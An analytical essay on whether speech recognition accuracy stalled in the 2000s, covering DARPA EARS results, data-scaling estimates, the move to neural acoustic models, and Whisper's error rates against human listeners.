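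Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of a speech company, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He wrote that DARPA had changed its priorities after the September 2001 attacks and was now funding a large project to interpret speech and text in several languages. He also objected to quoting one accuracy figure for all of speech recognition, since systems tuned for a narrow task were well over 90 per cent accurate. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether machines were still getting better at recognising ordinary conversation. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* similarly noted that Fortner was mostly describing stalled accuracy, not a dead field.

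Pieraccini also guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe". He offered no evidence for this, though it turned out to be a good guess.

### Possible causes of a plateau

A flat stretch in a record like this one has at least five possible causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The method is near its floor | Add more of an input and see whether error on a fixed test still falls |
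| The inputs have stopped growing | Look up how much data and compute developers used each year |
| The tests have become harder | Run one system on both the old test and the new one |
| The test has a floor of its own | Have two people transcribe the same recordings and compare them |
| People have stopped measuring | Find the date of the last comparable result |

The EARS teams ran the first check themselves. BBN, an American research company, increased its training speech from 370 hours to 2,300 and added the new transcripts to its language model. Its error rate on a fixed test fell from 24.6 to 21.5 per cent. IBM increased its training speech from 360 hours to 2,100, and its error rate fell from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent. Each doubling of the training speech removed 5 or 6 per cent of the errors, much like the LIMSI results on broadcasts a few years earlier. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues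 (2006) judged in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* that IBM's better algorithms had helped about as much as the extra data.

So the method had not reached a floor in 2004, and Fortner was wrong about data. He was closer to right about computing power, at least the computing time a finished recogniser spends on each recording. In 2003 the best system that ran in real time had an error rate of 25.9 per cent. The best rate was 18.2 per cent for systems allowed ten times the length of the recording, and 17.4 per cent for those with no time limit, one of which took 480 times the length of the recording.

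Each doubling of the speech data cut the error rate steadily, but by only 5 or 6 per cent. At that rate, going from 13.5 per cent to the final EARS target of 5.6 would take about 15 to 17 doublings, or between 50 and 350 million hours of recorded calls. That is even more than Moore's estimates, and it puts the target far out of the old method's reach with more data alone.

The supply of transcribed calls stopped growing. The EARS teams got about six times as much speech for the 2004 tests as they had before, but Woodland noted at the time that the budget was too small for as much as they wanted. Baker and colleagues mention a project to collect a million hours of speech in many languages, which they call seriously underfunded. IBM's 2017 telephone system was still trained on only about 2,000 hours of calls.

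The tests became harder too. In 2004 BBN and LIMSI's joint system had an error rate of 13.5 per cent on the progress test and 16.0 on that year's new recordings. The effect is even clearer for broadcasts, where the best error rate on NIST's 1998 test was 13.5 per cent and the EARS starting point in 2002 was 18.0, though no recogniser had got worse in between. In a 2002 trial, NIST found that meetings were about as hard as telephone calls when each speaker wore a microphone, but that a single distant microphone nearly doubled the error rate. A graph joining the telephone results up to 2004 to the later meeting results would have shown the error rate rising.

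Measured error rates also had a floor above zero, because human transcribers disagree about unclear speech. The EARS teams proposed scoring only the words on which two independent transcripts agreed, which tended to lower every error rate by about the same number of points. Leaving those points in makes the proportional improvement look smaller. If 4 points of the telephone error came from doubtful transcripts, the recognisers' own error fell from 23.8 to 9.5 rather than from 27.8 to 13.5, a drop of 60 per cent instead of 51.

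Progress may well have slowed after 2004, since there was little money left and few new recordings. The Carnegie Mellon check suggests that it did, although Fortner gives no details of the check. But most of the flat line he described covers a period without comparable tests.

### The weak component

A recogniser of that time chose the sentence H that best explained the recorded sound S, by looking for the highest value of

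P(H) × P(S | H)

This is the formula from phrase-based translation, with a language model supplying P(H). An acoustic model gave P(S | H), the probability of the sound if someone had said the sentence. It cut the recording into short overlapping slices, one starting every hundredth of a second. It then scored how well each slice fitted each speech sound, using sums of bell curves called Gaussian mixtures. A *hidden Markov model* kept the sounds of each word in order.

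Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen measured how much each component contributed. The January 2013 blog post *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* gives their results. They kept the acoustic model fixed, weakened the language model step by step, and tested each version on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary. The middle column gives the language model's uncertainty about the next word, expressed as a number of equally likely choices.

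| What the language model uses | Choices left | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two preceding words | 58 | 5.1 |
| The preceding word | 110 | 7.4 |
| Word frequencies only | 742 | 32.8 |
| Nothing | 4,987 | 69.2 |

Without help from context, the recogniser got more than two words in three wrong. In a 1978 experiment on single words from a list of over 26,000, the error rate was only 2.3 per cent, which the post treats as evidence of how well people can do. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because single words are easier than running speech. An update to the post adds that the settings used to balance the two models also make the comparison between machines and people imperfect. Still, the gap is so large that the acoustic model was the obvious place to look for improvement. The recogniser's test used recordings from the early 1990s and an even older method, so someone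 could have run it in 2008.

### Neural acoustic models

Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by the computer scientist Raj Reddy and his co-authors, describes the change. The network fitted into the existing design, so most of the recogniser stayed as it was and decades of work on it carried over. Researchers had tried smaller networks in the same role around 1990, but graphics processors now made it practical to train deeper ones.

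In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft trained both kinds of acoustic model on the same 309 hours of calls. On one set of calls from NIST's 2003 test, the error rate was 27.4 per cent with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5 per cent with the neural network, a reduction of about a third without any extra training speech. At a 5 or 6 per cent reduction in errors per doubling of training speech, the old method would have needed roughly 90 to 200 times as much speech for the same gain.

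The neural network's result would not have changed a chart of record scores, though, because BBN had reached 17.9 per cent on that set of calls in 2004, using seven times as much speech and a system that adjusted itself to each speaker. The network's advantage showed only in comparisons that gave both methods equal data, as was also true in translation.

Error rates on the Switchboard test soon fell to record lows. Seide and his colleagues had measured 23.6 per cent for the old acoustic model and 16.1 for the new one, and IBM reached 8.0 in 2015. Microsoft reached 5.8 in 2016, against its estimate of 5.9 for humans, and IBM reached 5.5 in 2017, against its own estimate of 5.1. IBM used slightly less recorded speech for its 2017 system than it had in 2004, so extra recordings can't account for the improvement. It came from larger and better networks and the computing power to train them.

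In 2014, Reddy and his co-authors wrote that recognisers still failed badly when the sound differed from the training recordings, even in ways a human listener would hardly notice.

### Moore's millions of hours

In 2003 Moore extrapolated that near-perfect recognition would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, which he treated as out of reach. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours in 2022, and a later version, Whisper large-v3, on at least 4.4 million.

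Moore had also estimated that the techniques of his day would need a hundred to a thousand times as much speech as a person hears. By his figure of 10,000 hours for a ten-year-old, large-v3 was trained on about 440 times as much. That falls within his range, but it may not mean that the old line was right and only more data was needed.

But nobody trained a recogniser like LIMSI's on that much speech, so the old line remains untested. Whisper is a single large encoder-decoder neural network, like those used in translation, with no Gaussian mixtures or separate language model. Its curve could have a different slope, starting height and floor.

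The source of the transcripts had also changed. LIMSI reported that detailed transcription took 20 to 40 hours of work per hour of speech. At that rate, transcribing Whisper's training set would have taken 14 to 27 million hours. OpenAI instead collected recordings from the internet that already had some kind of transcript. For large-v3, an earlier Whisper model transcribed about four million hours of the training audio. LIMSI had trained on machine transcripts in much the same way, and Baker and colleagues had recommended captioned online recordings as a source in 2009. Moore's extrapolation allowed for more data of the kind he knew, but it could not account for a reduction in the work needed to produce transcripts.

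Most importantly, the error is nowhere near zero. Moore's lines for LIMSI's 2002 results reach zero by 800,000 hours. According to the Whisper paper, its best English model, which had no special training for any of these tests, had the following error rates:

| Speech | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences, read aloud | 3.9 |
| Telephone calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 13.8 |
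| Telephone calls between friends and relatives (CallHome) | 17.6 |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 16.2 |
| Meetings, microphone on each speaker | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 36.4 |

IBM's 2017 system did much better on both kinds of telephone call, with error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 per cent after training on about 2,000 hours of speech. Some of the difference may come from transcription conventions, which only a specialised system can learn. But human-level results on the telephone test did not require a training set as large as Whisper's. In meetings, a distant microphone still roughly doubled the error, as NIST had found twenty years before.

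The extra data mainly helped Whisper handle more kinds of recording. On clearly read audiobooks, its error rate was 2.7 per cent, the same as a neural recogniser trained only on audiobooks. Across all 14 English tests in the comparison, Whisper averaged 12.8 per cent and the audiobook model 29.3 per cent. A developer who plotted only the audiobook score would have seen no improvement from hundreds of thousands of hours of extra speech.

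Speech recognition is still much less accurate for less common languages. The Whisper paper compared languages with different amounts of training speech and found that the error halved for every 16-fold increase. That is a reduction of about 16 per cent per doubling, nearly three times what the EARS teams got. Even so, a language with an error of 40 per cent would need 256 times as much speech to reach 10 per cent. For many languages, nobody has recorded and transcribed enough speech to make that possible.

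### Machines and people in a noisy pub

Telephone tests compare machines with transcribers who can replay the recording. UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* summarises a study by Chloe Patman of Cambridge University and Eleanor Chodroff of the University of Zurich that compared machines with ordinary listening in difficult conditions. The study played the same sentences to native speakers of British English and several recognisers, in either steady artificial noise or pub noise. In some recordings the speaker wore a cotton face mask. The sentences came without context, and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it, so a good language model helped less than usual.

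Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the human listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. The listeners did better than the other recognisers, including the default version of Whisper, trained on over 75 years of speech, and Meta's wav2vec 2.0, trained on 40 days of English speech.

Whisper also made different mistakes from the listeners. When listeners couldn't follow a sentence, they tended to write down the fragments they had caught, whereas Whisper was more likely to produce a complete, grammatical sentence with wrong information in it. For someone who relies on the transcript, an invented phrase can do more harm than a missing one, but word error rate may count the two alike. UZH News also quotes Chodroff's view that considerable challenges remain in almost all languages other than English.

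### What an observer could have inferred in 2008

By 2008 the EARS results, IBM's and BBN's experiments with extra training speech, and Moore's extrapolations had all been published. They gave no good reason to think that the error rate had reached a floor. The last two results on a fixed test had shown large improvements, and adding more speech was still reducing the error when the experiments ended.

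An observer could reasonably have rejected the feasibility claim for the old method, at least if most of the improvement had to come from more data. The return per doubling and the remaining gap were enough to calculate that the method would need 50 million hours or more of transcribed speech. Even if that figure were a hundred times too high, the observer could still have concluded that nobody would transcribe enough. Moore's advice to look for a change in approach was sound, although his forecast of near-zero error was not.

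The claim about the field was more open. About half of IBM's progress had come from better algorithms, which gave some reason to expect more of them, and neural networks were one possible source. In 2004 LIMSI's part of the joint telephone system included a neural language model that cut the error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In 2006 Chen and colleagues described neural-network methods for transforming the sound as "increasingly successful". These gains were small, and the systems still used Gaussian mixtures, so the results justified paying attention to neural networks but not forecasting that machines would match human transcribers by 2017.

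The observer could also have asked for a new measurement. Only the EARS teams had access to the answers to the progress test, but researchers had come to use NIST's 2003 recordings as ordinary test material. Running a current recogniser on those recordings would have shown whether speech recognition had improved during the four years without a telephone test.
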